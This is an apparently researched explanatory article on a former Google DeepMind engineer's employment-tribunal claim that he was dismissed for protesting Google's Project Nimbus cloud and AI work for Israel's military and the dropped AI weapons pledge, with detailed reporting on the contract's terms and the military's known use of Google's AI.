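# The Google DeepMind dismissal claim over Israeli military contracts and the dropped AI weapons pledge

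## What did the engineer do, and how did he lose his job?

Google DeepMind, Google's London-based artificial intelligence laboratory, develops the Gemini models, which run Google's chatbot and many of its other AI products. In May 2026 the Guardian and other outlets reported that a former research engineer at the London office had brought a claim against Google in an employment tribunal, the court-like body that decides disputes between workers and employers in England and Wales. He says Google dismissed him for internally criticising its work for the Israeli military and its decision to drop a promise about AI weapons. Google rejects his account, and no tribunal is known to have ruled on the claim.

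He objected to Google supplying cloud computing and AI to Israeli forces accused of committing genocide in Gaza. The best-known contract for this is Project Nimbus, a 2021 deal reported at $1.2 billion, under which Google and Amazon provide such services to the Israeli state. He also objected that in February 2025 Google had removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, from its AI Principles, the company's published policy on developing and using AI.

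The engineer, who is of Palestinian heritage, has not made his name public. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he told the Guardian that working at a leading AI laboratory had once been "a childhood dream", but as Google signed more deals, going in each day came to feel like "betraying humanity and your people". The law firm Leigh Day represents him. Foxglove, a campaign group that works on technology and the rights of tech workers, supports the case. Its announcement, *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, is the fullest public statement of his side.

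Almost everything the public knows about the engineer's conduct comes from him, through either Foxglove or the Guardian. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* follows Foxglove's announcement closely, at times sentence by sentence, and adds a reply from Google. The Guardian interviewed him and cited the claim, and IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee* and NDTV both retell the newspaper's report. Three outlets that agree on a detail may therefore be repeating one man's statement, and differences between them may be errors in the retelling.

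### Posts, emails and a petition

No published account gives dates for his individual steps, but Google changed its principles in February 2025 and his job ended that autumn.

Foxglove describes him questioning Google's support for the Israeli military on internal discussion forums, by email and on flyers. The text of his forum posts is not public. In the same period, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who is not the claimant, began sharing news articles about Project Nimbus in internal channels after returning from maternity leave in August 2025. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that, according to Liguori, posts containing the word "genocide" disappeared on the ground that they broke internal policies against "aggressive language". This is one person's recollection, and it concerns only her own posts. If she is right, Google would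 not tolerate the central word of his campaign on its own forums, whatever the argument around it.

He seems to have used email to raise both the war in Gaza and the 2025 change to the AI Principles. Foxglove says he raised the war by email, among other means, while IBTimes UK describes messages about the change in which he also urged staff to consider forming a union. NDTV places the emails about the principles after the flyers, but the other accounts don't give the order.

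The petition belonged to the second grievance. It called on Google to reverse the change and restore the pledge, and several hundred employees signed it. Here the accounts differ about his part. Foxglove says he "helped organise" the petition; Computer Weekly says he signed it. Both can be true, since people who organise petitions usually sign them, but they describe different degrees of prominence. If Google's managers knew him as an organiser, they had more reason to connect him with the campaign than if his was one name among hundreds. (A later letter, in which more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive in April 2026 to refuse classified work for the Pentagon, is a separate matter. He had left by then.)

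He also encouraged colleagues to join United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. According to IBTimes UK, he saw this as part of raising awareness inside the company, and the tribunal claim refers to it. The union drive continued after he lost his job. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that the roughly 1,200 London staff would soon vote on a union.

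### The flyers

He distributed flyers inside DeepMind's London offices, and Foxglove mentions posters as well. The flyers are the best-documented part of his campaign because the press has printed two sentences from them.

The engineer wrote the sentence "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide". He stated as fact, without "alleged" or "accused of", that Google supplies these forces, that what it supplies is military AI, and that the forces are committing genocide. Google disputes at least the second claim. In a statement to Time magazine that Breese quotes, a spokesperson described its Israeli work as "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Israel rejects the charge of genocide. Someone could therefore accept that Google sells cloud services to Israel's defence ministry and still call the sentence false.

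In the flyers, he also asked readers, "Is your paycheck worth this?" He was asking colleagues, not management, to weigh their salaries against what the company does with their work, and possibly to act on the answer. The question also applied to the many people at DeepMind whose work is far from any battlefield (Liguori's project concerned the flow of power through electricity grids), because the same company pays them.

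That makes it the harsher of the two sentences for an employee to find at their desk. It also follows closely from the belief he now relies on in the tribunal, that no one should be complicit in war crimes. Someone who holds that belief has a reason to address staff as well as the board, because a charge of complicity applies to everyone who contributes. An employer could see the same words as pressure on colleagues, but Google has not commented publicly on the flyers.

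### The meetings

At some point after the petition, Google called him in. Foxglove says that in meetings with the human resources team he was "given the strong impression" that the company actively discouraged two kinds of message, which almost exactly match his own two grievances: criticism of the change to the AI Principles, and anything linking Google UK to the war in Gaza.

Computer Weekly describes one meeting and says the engineer was "actively discouraged" from such communications, leaving out Foxglove's word "impression". NDTV describes meetings with a manager and does not mention human resources. The missing "impression" is the most important difference. An instruction to stop would probably appear in Google's notes of the meeting or in a later letter, which a tribunal could read. Google could respond to an impression, though perhaps correct, by saying that nobody told him to stop.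 Foxglove's more careful wording is safer to rely on, because Foxglove is on his side and had every reason to put the point as strongly as the facts allowed.

Foxglove and Computer Weekly both say that he handed out more flyers and posters after the meetings, and then lost his job. He can point out that the company had shown it disliked the content of his messages shortly before then. If Google ever argues that he broke a rule, it can say that he knew its position and carried on. It does not currently argue that in public, because it says he resigned.

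### Resigned or dismissed

Foxglove says that Google dismissed the engineer, while Google's position, according to reports derived from the Guardian, is that he resigned. NDTV says he denies "resigning voluntarily as the company concluded". If "concluded" is accurate, Google may have inferred a resignation from something he said or did, but this is a guess based on one verb in a second-hand report. Neither NDTV nor IBTimes UK describes a resignation letter or any words of his that Google took as a resignation.

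The press reports also describe his departure differently. Computer Weekly writes that Google "formally dismissed" him, and IBTimes UK that he was "effectively removed from his role". A formal dismissal normally involves a letter, and a company that had sent one could hardly then claim that the employee had resigned. "Effectively" fits the known dispute better because it suggests an ending that each side could describe in its own way, though the documents may show otherwise.

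Liguori's departure a year later was an undisputed resignation. She announced her departure and her reasons in an internal letter, as Biddle (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, and then spoke to the press under her own name. Nothing comparable has surfaced from the engineer.

The date is also uncertain. Foxglove puts the dismissal in October 2025, while Computer Weekly, IBTimes UK and NDTV say he lost his job in September. Two of those three share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But Computer Weekly otherwise follows Foxglove's text so closely that its different month looks like a deliberate change, and he more likely stopped working in September. October could be a mistake, or it could be the month his employment formally ended. Those two dates can be far apart. Liguori stopped working in April 2026, using sick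 leave and holiday, and Breese gives the date of her official resignation as 20 October.

### Google's answer and the state of the claim

Google has said little about the case. In its fullest reply, a DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the engineer's account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that the company would not comment further for now. The spokesperson did not specify what was inaccurate, so the denial may cover the whole story or only the word "dismissed". The spokesperson also did not give another version of what happened with the flyers or the meetings.

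The spokesperson added that Google would not terminate an employee for sharing opinions or engaging in constructive debate in line with company policies. This assurance does not extend to speech that the policies forbid. If Liguori is right about the deleted posts, Google treated the word "genocide" as a breach of its rules in at least some settings in 2025, so a flyer built around that word might not be covered. Google also told Computer Weekly that it respects every employee's right to join a union and does not treat union members differently.

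A more general statement followed in October 2026, when the BBC asked Google about staff who were resigning over its military contracts. A spokesperson said the company has dedicated channels for raising concerns and "strict workplace policies in place to prevent retaliation of any kind", according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). The statement does not address the engineer's claim, and the existence of a policy is poor evidence of what happened in a particular meeting.

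The engineer told Foxglove that Google had fired him "for stating the obvious", namely that "our work on AI was sold to facilitate genocide". He has remained anonymous. The accounts give no reason for this, but Google employees at the time signed lifelong agreements not to disparage the company. Breese reports that an executive told UK staff only in November 2026 that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving.

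He brings three claims: unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and whistleblowing detriment, which means an employer harming a worker for reporting wrongdoing. On the whistleblowing claim, Foxglove says he was trying to alert colleagues and management that Google was failing to meet its obligation under international law to prevent genocide. This claim rests on his grievance about Gaza. The dropped pledge was the subject of the petition and some of his emails, but its relevance to this claim is less obvious because Foxglove names no legal obligation that Google broke by rewriting its AI Principles. As reported, none of the three claims is specifically about union activity.

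The date he filed the claim is not public. In May 2026, IBTimes UK noted that Google had given no detailed public response to it and that no employment court had made findings. By early December 2026, no press report had described a hearing or a written defence, and none of the tribunal rulings that the government publishes online was recognisably about his case. Google may well have filed a defence that nobody outside the case has seen. He could also have settled or withdrawn the claim without the public noticing, particularly since his name is not public.

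## What does Google's cloud contract with Israel say?

The engineer's complaint about Gaza depends on what Google sells to Israel and how far Google can control its use. The full contract for Project Nimbus is secret. Outsiders know its terms from an overview on an Israeli government website, documents leaked from Google and Israel's Finance Ministry, and what officials on both sides have told reporters. These sources conflict on whether Google may suspend a customer who breaks its rules.

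### What Israel bought

A government that buys cloud services keeps its data and runs its programs on machines in the provider's data centres, and pays for the storage and processing power it uses. Its agencies, from the tax office to the army, can also choose ready-made software from the same catalogue. According to The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* (2024), Google's side of Nimbus includes AI tools that detect objects in images and video, services for storing and analysing large amounts of data, and office products such as videoconferencing.

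Israel had administrative reasons to want this. The State Comptroller, Israel's state auditor, found in *Government Ministries' use of the Public Cloud* (2021) that government offices used on average only 2% of the capacity of their own computing infrastructure in 2018. By July 2020 they had moved 102 of their thousands of systems to the cloud. The auditor also approved of bringing Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), into Nimbus, because sharing one project would save money.

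Google and Amazon won the main part of the project, supplying the cloud itself, in April 2021, beating Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. A month later, the government announced that both companies had signed (Teitelbaum, 2021, *AWS and Google set to generate 3,000 new jobs*). The Finance Ministry ran the tender, in which companies bid on conditions that the buyer sets. When Bloomberg asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Nimbus, he called it a request for proposals from that ministry. This was accurate but incomplete, because the Israeli description that KQED quotes also lists the Ministry of Defense and the IDF among the bodies leading the project, and the Finance Ministry itself announced in 2021 that the deal would serve the "defense establishment".

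The Times of Israel's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services* reported $1.2 billion, or 4 billion shekels, as the value of the whole tender, covering both Google and Amazon Web Services. NDTV, reporting the same announcement, described the 4 billion shekels as an initial investment in cloud sites inside Israel. Google itself expected revenue of $1.26 billion over seven years, including sales to local governments and health care providers, according to papers that The New York Times reviewed. It expected about $525 million of this from the Ministry of Defense and $208 million from the rest of central government.

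Google therefore expected the Defense Ministry to be its largest Nimbus customer, with roughly two-fifths of the revenue. The forecast doesn't show how the ministry would use the software, since a defence ministry also needs payroll and email, but it does make it hard to describe the military as an incidental user.

Google usually replies, as it did to Time, that it does not aim Nimbus at secret or sensitive military work tied to weapons or intelligence. Part of this may be right. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes two confidential Google reports, one written before the company won the bid and one after. According to them, Nimbus would handle unclassified work from the Defense Ministry and from Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, while a separate contract code-named "Natrolite" would cover classified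 work. Google did not answer The Intercept's question about its role in Natrolite.

The same reports describe a "Classified Team" inside Google. Its members would be Israeli nationals with security clearances, who could receive information from the state that they could not share with Google and would take part in joint drills with security agencies. Google had no such arrangement with any other government at the time. Perhaps the team existed mainly to protect the data centres against attack, but it is more than a ministry would need to move routine files to the cloud.

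The companies agreed to build data centres in Israel and keep the government's data there. In *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done* (Orbach, 2021), Boaz Maoz, then head of Google Cloud in Israel, said Google would build three centres, as Israel required, and serve the government from two locations abroad until they opened. The government wanted them open by 2023. The contract runs for at least seven years, according to The Jerusalem Post. Israel can extend it to as many as 23, "with limited ability for Google to walk away", according to Google's later internal report.

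### Whose rules apply

Cloud providers normally set rules for their customers through terms of service and an acceptable use policy. Google's standard cloud terms forbid uses that violate other people's legal rights or that can cause death, serious harm or injury. Google has repeatedly told the press that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to comply with both documents. In October 2024 an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company kept its Nimbus work consistent with its AI Principles. Walker answered that everything on Google's public cloud is subject to the same two documents.

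The best evidence against this assurance is a 63-page overview of the contract, which the Israeli government posted on its public contracting portal. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* reported its contents in 2024. According to the overview, Israel adjusted the suppliers' service agreements, and only these Adjusted Terms of Service govern the services it uses. The overview also allows the government to "make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue.

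Nobody outside the deal has published the Adjusted Terms of Service. The Finance Ministry told The Intercept that they are confidential, and Google's spokesperson would not discuss them. The adjusted terms may keep much of Google's standard text, including some of its prohibitions. That would explain how Maoz could tell Orbach in 2021 that Google's terms did not contradict the contract. It would also let Google say, loosely, that "our" terms govern Nimbus. But Google's links lead to its public terms, which, according to the overview, do not apply.

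A further contract document that The Intercept reviewed is blunter but covers only the "digital marketplace", where Israeli government users can get other companies' software that Google hosts. It rules out restrictions "of any kind, including 'permitted use' rules" on services in this marketplace, and lets government clients move any type of system or information to the service, including vital and highly sensitive systems. The "permitted use" line applies to the marketplace, though people sometimes quote it as if it governed all of Nimbus. The overview's wording on Google's own catalogue does come close to the same result.

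Google's lawyers had expected terms like these. On 10 December 2020, before Google submitted its bid, company lawyer Edward du Boulay wrote to executives that if Google won it would "need to accept a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He warned that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages over certain breaches. The email, which The Intercept also obtained, shows that the executives knew what kind of contract they were bidding for, but it is a forecast and not evidence of what Google finally signed.

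According to The Intercept, Google's internal report from before it won the contract warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its services. Google could not restrict what the Defense Ministry or the security agency moved to the cloud, and customers could use the services for any purpose that did not break the laws that applied to them. In the report written after the win, Google accepted that any conflict between its own terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the way "most advantageous to the customer".

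That later report also discusses the acceptable use policy, which Israel did agree to follow. Google saw a "relatively low risk" of a breach, since the government "should not be posting harmful content itself". This apparently referred to material such as viruses and illegal images. The policy also bans violating the legal rights of others, which could cover far more, but the remark suggests that Google did not expect to enforce that ban against a military operation.

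### Can Google suspend the service?

In May 2021 reporters asked Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the Finance Ministry, whether the companies could shut down their services. Communications Today reported his answer: "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." Ganz added that the contracts bar the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. If so, Google could not stop serving the army while it still served schools.

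In October 2025, +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published more detail with the Hebrew site Local Call and the Guardian. The Guardian had obtained leaked Finance Ministry papers, including what the reporters describe as a finalised version of the contract. According to +972's article, which The Wire republished, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service, and would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they did. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, the only limits on Israel are that it must not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

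The ban on restrictions also applies if a company later changes its policies. If the leaked terms are genuine, restoring the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, as the engineer's petition asked, would not have given Google contractual grounds to withdraw from Nimbus.

However, the strongest evidence for Google's public position comes from documents prepared for its own executives, which The New York Times reviewed. The Times reported that Israel refused to write Google's AI Principles into the contract but said Google could suspend customers who violated its terms of service and acceptable use policy.

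The two accounts may describe different stages of the deal. The New York Times reports what Israel told Google during negotiations, whereas the Guardian's papers reportedly include the final text. The contract may also allow suspension only in cases too narrow to matter, such as a government office spreading malware. Or one set of reporters may have misread a complicated contract. Ganz's public statement, made in the month of signing, agrees with the leaked papers, as does Google's remark that conflicts would be settled in the customer's favour. It is therefore more likely than not that the contract bans suspension, though it would have to be published to settle the question.

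Google disputes the whole investigation. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts reportedly require them to sidestep legal* quotes a spokesperson as saying that, as is common in public sector agreements, a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract". This is a fair objection to Ganz's answer, which concerned the tender requirements, and to du Boulay's email, but it doesn't address the claim that the Guardian had a finalised version. Google declined to tell the reporters which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The Finance Ministry also refused to discuss the terms, but said that both companies are "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

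### The coded payments

Foreign courts can reach data stored in Israel because Google and Amazon are American companies. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American law enforcement agencies can compel US-based cloud providers to hand over data stored abroad. Such orders often forbid the provider from telling the customer. Israeli officials worried that a foreign prosecutor could obtain their data this way without Israel finding out, perhaps in a case about human rights abuses against Palestinians.

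According to the leaked papers, Israel required the companies to signal secret handovers of its data by making payments. The reporters call this the "winking mechanism"; the contract calls the payments "special compensation". Suppose an Italian court orders Google to hand over Israeli government data and forbids it to tell Israel. Within 24 hours of handing over the data, Google must pay the Israeli government 3,900 shekels. Italy's international dialling code is 39, and zeros fill the sum out to four digits, so an official who sees the payment knows that Italy has the data. If Google concludes that the gag order forbids even this signal, it must pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000). Israel would then know that some country has obtained data, but not which one.

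Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and could break a company's duty to keep a subpoena secret. Other experts thought it might obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. The Israeli officials who drafted it also noted that their demands "might collide" with US law, and that the companies might then have to break either the contract or the law.

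Google said that the accusations were false and that it was "categorically wrong" to suggest it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or anywhere else. Amazon said it has no processes in place to get around its confidentiality obligations. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless". Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever used the code, and no such payment is publicly known.

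These denials are mostly about conduct, and a company could truthfully say it obeys the law even after signing such a clause, if it never intended to honour the clause where a court forbade it. The code is known only from the leaked papers, but Google's reports support the general idea behind it. In the report written after Google won the contract, staff noted that the company must not respond to law enforcement requests for data without consulting the Israeli authorities, and in some cases getting their approval. They warned that this "could cause us to breach international legal orders / law" in 2021, four years before the company called the idea absurd. The earlier report includes a duty to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign governments' requests for access.

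### What Google's advisers said before it signed

About four months before Google announced the deal, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants advised executives on the risks. They wrote that Google's cloud services might help customers violate human rights, or be linked to such violations, and mentioned Israeli activity in the West Bank. They also warned of harm to Google's reputation.

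The consultants were from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies on human rights. According to the documents that The New York Times and The Intercept reviewed, BSR advised Google not to provide AI and machine learning tools to Israel's military and other sensitive customers. It also worried that Google would know little about how customers used the technology, and recommended checks that they used it as intended. It wanted the contract to include the AI Principles, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for surveillance or weapons, or to harm people.

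Google had withheld AI from sensitive customers in other countries but not in Israel. The contract did not include the principles. Google's staff also recommended getting further assurances from Israel before going ahead, and The Intercept could not establish whether Israel gave any. According to the internal report, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the bid personally with full knowledge of the risks.

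A risk assessment is meant to list what could go wrong, and commissioning one is better than not. BSR wrote its assessment more than two years before the war in Gaza began and did not find that Google's services had harmed anyone. But it advised Google to withhold a specific product from a specific customer, and Google sold that customer the product. An engineer who later objected to Google supplying AI to the Israeli military was raising a concern that Google's own paid consultants had raised before it signed the contract. Google told The New York Times that it follows a consistent process for public sector contracts, including compliance with its AI Principles, though whether Nimbus complied with them is a separate question.

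### Why Microsoft could cut off a military unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms of service prohibit such use. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain services, including cloud storage and AI services, to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense.

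Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions and kept working for Israel on cybersecurity. But it acted within two months of a newspaper report, while its review was still going on, by enforcing its ordinary terms.

Microsoft also did so without reading the customer's files. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers used the company's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. They found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. This evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing.

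Google has a similar rule against looking at customers' data. Maoz told Orbach that Google does not look at Israel's data and has no back door into it. Google's "very limited visibility" is therefore partly a normal feature of cloud computing. But Microsoft's review shows that a provider can still learn a lot from its own bills and emails, and Google presumably has records of what the Defense Ministry buys. Limited visibility makes misuse harder to discover, but it can't fully explain why a company couldn't act once someone else exposed the misuse.

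The contracts are the more important difference. Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender and serves Israel's government and military under separate agreements. According to +972's article, Google and Amazon won partly because they were willing to accept the ban on restricting service. Engadget, citing the Guardian, reports that Microsoft lost in part because it refused some of Israel's terms. If so, Microsoft could act in 2025 because it had refused those terms in 2021. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the surveillance recordings to Amazon's cloud, which the Nimbus terms cover, but did not mention Google's cloud.

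If Google took the same step, it would apparently break its contract and owe penalties whose size is not public. According to Google's internal report, Israel would have exclusive jurisdiction over any dispute. "Unable" may therefore be too strong, because Google could switch off a service and accept the consequences, which a company of its size could probably bear. It has given no sign of wanting to. In 2021, when Orbach asked what would happen if employees demanded that Google cancel the contract, Maoz said that the company listened to its staff but that their opinions did not affect how it ran its business. "We will honor every word in the contract," he said.

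## What is known of the Israeli military's use of Google's technology?

The Project Nimbus contract apparently lets the Israeli government use anything in Google's cloud catalogue, but that doesn't prove the military has used any of it. Arguments about Nimbus often conflate whether the military is a customer, which of Google's AI services it can use, and what it has done with them. There is strong evidence that the military is a customer, and good evidence that it asked for Google's AI during the war and got at least some of it. There is little evidence of what soldiers and intelligence officers then did with it, and the most detailed reports concern other companies.

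### Google's standing reply

Google has answered most reports on the subject with versions of the same statement. Spokesperson Anna Kowalczyk gave a full version in spring 2024 for The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*. She said Nimbus is for workloads that Israeli ministries run on Google's commercial cloud. She added that it was "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified workloads, or at military ones "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". A workload is any job a customer runs on the provider's machines, such as a payroll system or a program that sorts photographs.

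The phrase "directed at" concerns what Google intends the service for. Customers can use a general-purpose service in ways its seller didn't intend, so the statement could be true even if an intelligence unit kept a surveillance database on Google's servers. The statement also leaves open whether the military is a customer and whether it uses Google's AI. Google does deny aiming the Nimbus work at weapons or spying, and proof that its staff had knowingly built a targeting system for the army under Nimbus would contradict that denial.

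Google's wording also varies. Kowalczyk's version seems to cover any military workload relevant to weapons, classified or not. A version in TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry*, from April 2024, covers only "highly sensitive or classified military workloads", which would leave out, say, unclassified software for managing missile stocks. That October, Google's Kent Walker made an even narrower claim, telling staff that the contract was not directed "at specific military classified sensitive information", according to a transcript that The Intercept obtained. These differences may be accidental, but in none of these versions does Google say that Nimbus has no military side.

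Every version also covers only Nimbus, not Google's free consumer products or the separate contract for classified work that Google's internal reports mention.

### The Defense Ministry's landing zone

The clearest evidence that the military is a Google customer is a draft contract that TIME saw, dated 27 March 2024, nearly six months into the war in Gaza. According to the draft, Israel's Defense Ministry already had a "landing zone" in Google Cloud. A landing zone is a customer's own secured, preconfigured area of the cloud, where it can move its data and applications and use the provider's AI services.

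The ministry now wanted to open the landing zone to "multiple units and sub-units". Google's consultants would help design the system and automate parts of it, so that different units could use it under common security rules. The draft calls this "phase 2" of the ministry's project. Google would charge more than $1 million for the advice, after a 15% discount because of the "Nimbus framework". Work was due to start on 14 April and last a year.

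The copy that TIME saw was unsigned. In a comment on the document, also dated 27 March, a Google employee asked for a version ready to sign, saying it would be signed "offline as it's an Israel/Nimbus deal". The two sides were therefore probably close to signing, though TIME could not show that they did or that the expansion went ahead. The missing signatures matter less as evidence about the landing zone, which the draft describes as something the ministry had already set up.

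A few days before TIME published these details, a Google spokesperson had told the magazine that Nimbus was for ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education". The words "such as" made this literally true, but the list on its own was misleading because it omitted the Defense Ministry, which had been negotiating with Google to expand its use of the cloud. When TIME asked about the draft contract, Google declined to comment further. The statement that Kowalczyk gave The Intercept a few weeks later did not mention the four civilian ministries.

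The draft is consistent with advice that Google received before it signed the deal. That advice listed the Defense Ministry among the "sensitive customers", according to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald republished. Google doesn't dispute any of this in its standing reply. The draft doesn't show what the units would use the cloud for, and software for personnel records would need a landing zone as much as software for analysing drone footage.

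### The arms makers

Nimbus also covers two state-owned Israeli arms manufacturers, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries. Both appear in a 63-page procurement document that the Israeli government first published in 2021 and later updated. According to The Intercept, an appendix lists them among the bodies "required to purchase" their cloud services from the winning bidders. Most of the listed bodies are civilian, such as the Bank of Israel and the airports authority. Rafael makes the Spike missile and the Iron Dome air defence system, and Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Heron drone, which the air force has flown over Gaza.

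The requirement applies only if either arms maker needs cloud services. The firm must then buy them from Google or Amazon unless two government committees grant an exemption. The document doesn't specify which services the arms makers should buy or from which of the two companies.

There is better evidence of purchases from Amazon than from Google. Rafael announced in 2023 that it had begun moving some "unclassified" work to Amazon's cloud. Shamali (2025), summarising a later investigation by The Intercept, writes that Amazon supplied both firms with cloud computing and AI in 2024 and 2025. The Intercept wrote in May 2025 that Google sells cloud services to Israel Aerospace Industries through Nimbus, but it did not describe the services, so this evidence is not enough to connect Google with a particular weapon.

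When The Intercept asked how work for weapons manufacturers was consistent with the claim that Nimbus does not involve weapons, Kowalczyk repeated the standing statement and declined to answer specific questions. An arms company's email is arguably not a workload "relevant to weapons", but a simulation of a missile in flight plainly is. The purchasing rule doesn't distinguish between these kinds of work, so it doesn't contradict the statement, but it gives Google potential customers whose whole business is weapons.

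### The AI that the military can use

The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) gave the first detailed picture of the AI on offer under Nimbus. The reporter had found training documents and videos on a publicly accessible website for Nimbus users. According to these materials, Israeli agencies could use the full range of Google Cloud's AI tools, including tools to detect faces, sort images automatically, follow objects through video and run "sentiment analysis", which is supposed to work out people's emotions from pictures, speech or writing. The materials also mentioned online courses for particular agencies and gave the Defense Ministry as an example.

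Google trains Cloud Vision itself and limits its features, so it can find a face in a picture but doesn't identify the person. AutoML is less restricted, because customers use Google's computers to train a model on their own data, such as a set of labelled photographs, to recognise whatever they choose. A government with a database of faces could therefore try to use AutoML to build the facial recognition tool that Google leaves out of Cloud Vision.

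At one online training session, someone asked whether Nimbus could help determine if a person was lying. The Google engineer joked about being scared to answer, then said it could in principle. Researchers generally regard such lie detection as junk science. Even the ordinary tools had obvious limits. In one demonstration, Cloud Vision labeled a famous Sydney amusement park as an amusement park with 64% confidence and as a Hindu temple with 74% confidence.

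Most of these were Google's standard training materials for cloud customers, and they did not specify how Israel would use the tools. They show what was available in 2022, more than a year before the war, but later documents are needed to learn whether the army wanted it.

The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack*, published in January 2025, is the best source on this. It draws on internal documents from Google's cloud division. In the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, an employee in that division escalated the Israeli Defense Ministry's requests for more access to Google's AI. The ministry urgently wanted to expand its use of Vertex, a service that lets customers apply AI to their own data. The employee warned that the military would turn to Amazon if Google was slow. (Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post.) In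 mid-November the same employee thanked a colleague for helping to handle the request.

Google staff asked for more AI access for the IDF in the spring and summer of 2024. In late November, an employee requested access to Gemini because the IDF wanted to build its own AI assistant to process documents and audio. The Post reports that Google fulfilled requests from the military, but it doesn't say whether this one was granted. Google, Amazon and the IDF declined to comment.

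The Gemini request matters for the engineer's case because DeepMind, where he worked, develops Gemini. A manager could have told a DeepMind researcher that Vision and AutoML were another division's business, since they were Google Cloud products. It is harder to say that if the army is asking for DeepMind's own model.

Google's statement is still compatible with the Post's documents, which do not indicate how the Defense Ministry planned to use Vertex. An assistant for documents and audio might summarise procurement forms or process intercepted phone calls. But an employee who pushes through an army's request in the opening weeks of a war is working for a military customer. Google's denial therefore depends on its last few words, about weapons and intelligence services, which outsiders do not have the information to check.

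The engineer's flyer accused Google of providing "military AI". The Post's documents support this if he meant AI that Google supplies to a military, but not if he meant AI built for fighting, because Vertex and Gemini are general-purpose products that Google also sells to banks and retailers.

Nimbus customers can also get other companies' software through Google. According to a spreadsheet that The Intercept reviewed, this includes Foundry, a data analysis tool made by Palantir, an American defence contractor. The journalist James Bamford has reported that the Israeli military uses Palantir's software extensively for targeting in Gaza. However, no published document shows that the army's targeting software runs on Google's cloud. Palantir sells products other than Foundry and can run them elsewhere.

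### What officials have said about combat

Two Israeli officials have publicly credited commercial technology with helping in the fighting. Gaby Portnoy, then head of the government's National Cyber Directorate, told a conference in early 2024 that "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting" thanks to the Nimbus public cloud. He called them a significant part of the victory and added, "I will not elaborate". The Post took the remarks from an article by the Israeli media outlet that hosted the conference.

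The other was Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the military's top information technology officer. In a 2024 lecture, she described how AI had brought Israel "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, while the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services appeared on a screen behind her. This account comes from an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025). +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained a recording of the lecture. In an article republished by Responsible Statecraft, they called the lecture the first public confirmation that the army was using civilian companies' cloud storage and AI in the war.

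These statements are better evidence than an outsider's suspicion, since both officials were in a position to know. But the statements are vague. Portnoy named Nimbus, which includes two companies' clouds, and Dembinsky showed three companies' logos. Neither is on record linking a particular Google service to a particular operation, and officials at industry events have reasons to flatter suppliers and their own modernisation projects. Still, if Portnoy was right, Nimbus had helped the army fight within months of the start of the war. Google could reply that the work was never directed at that purpose.

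One reason the army needed outside help was that its own systems were crashing early in the war, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication that summarised the same +972 investigation. Security sources described a dramatic rise in purchases from Google, Amazon and Microsoft after October 2023. The investigation also found that Israel had loosened a restriction that kept classified data out of Nimbus. This would bear directly on Google's denial that the work is aimed at classified workloads. But Nimbus has two suppliers, and the finding doesn't establish that any classified data went to Google.

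### Targeting and surveillance

The most serious suspicion is that Google's cloud helps the army choose whom to bomb. In April 2024 TIME reported that there was "no evidence" of Google Cloud being used for targeting. It added that the AI system described in the Israeli press as selecting targets for air strikes would probably need cloud computing. The system could run on the army's own cloud, however, since Dembinsky said in her lecture that her unit already ran an "operational cloud" on internal military servers.

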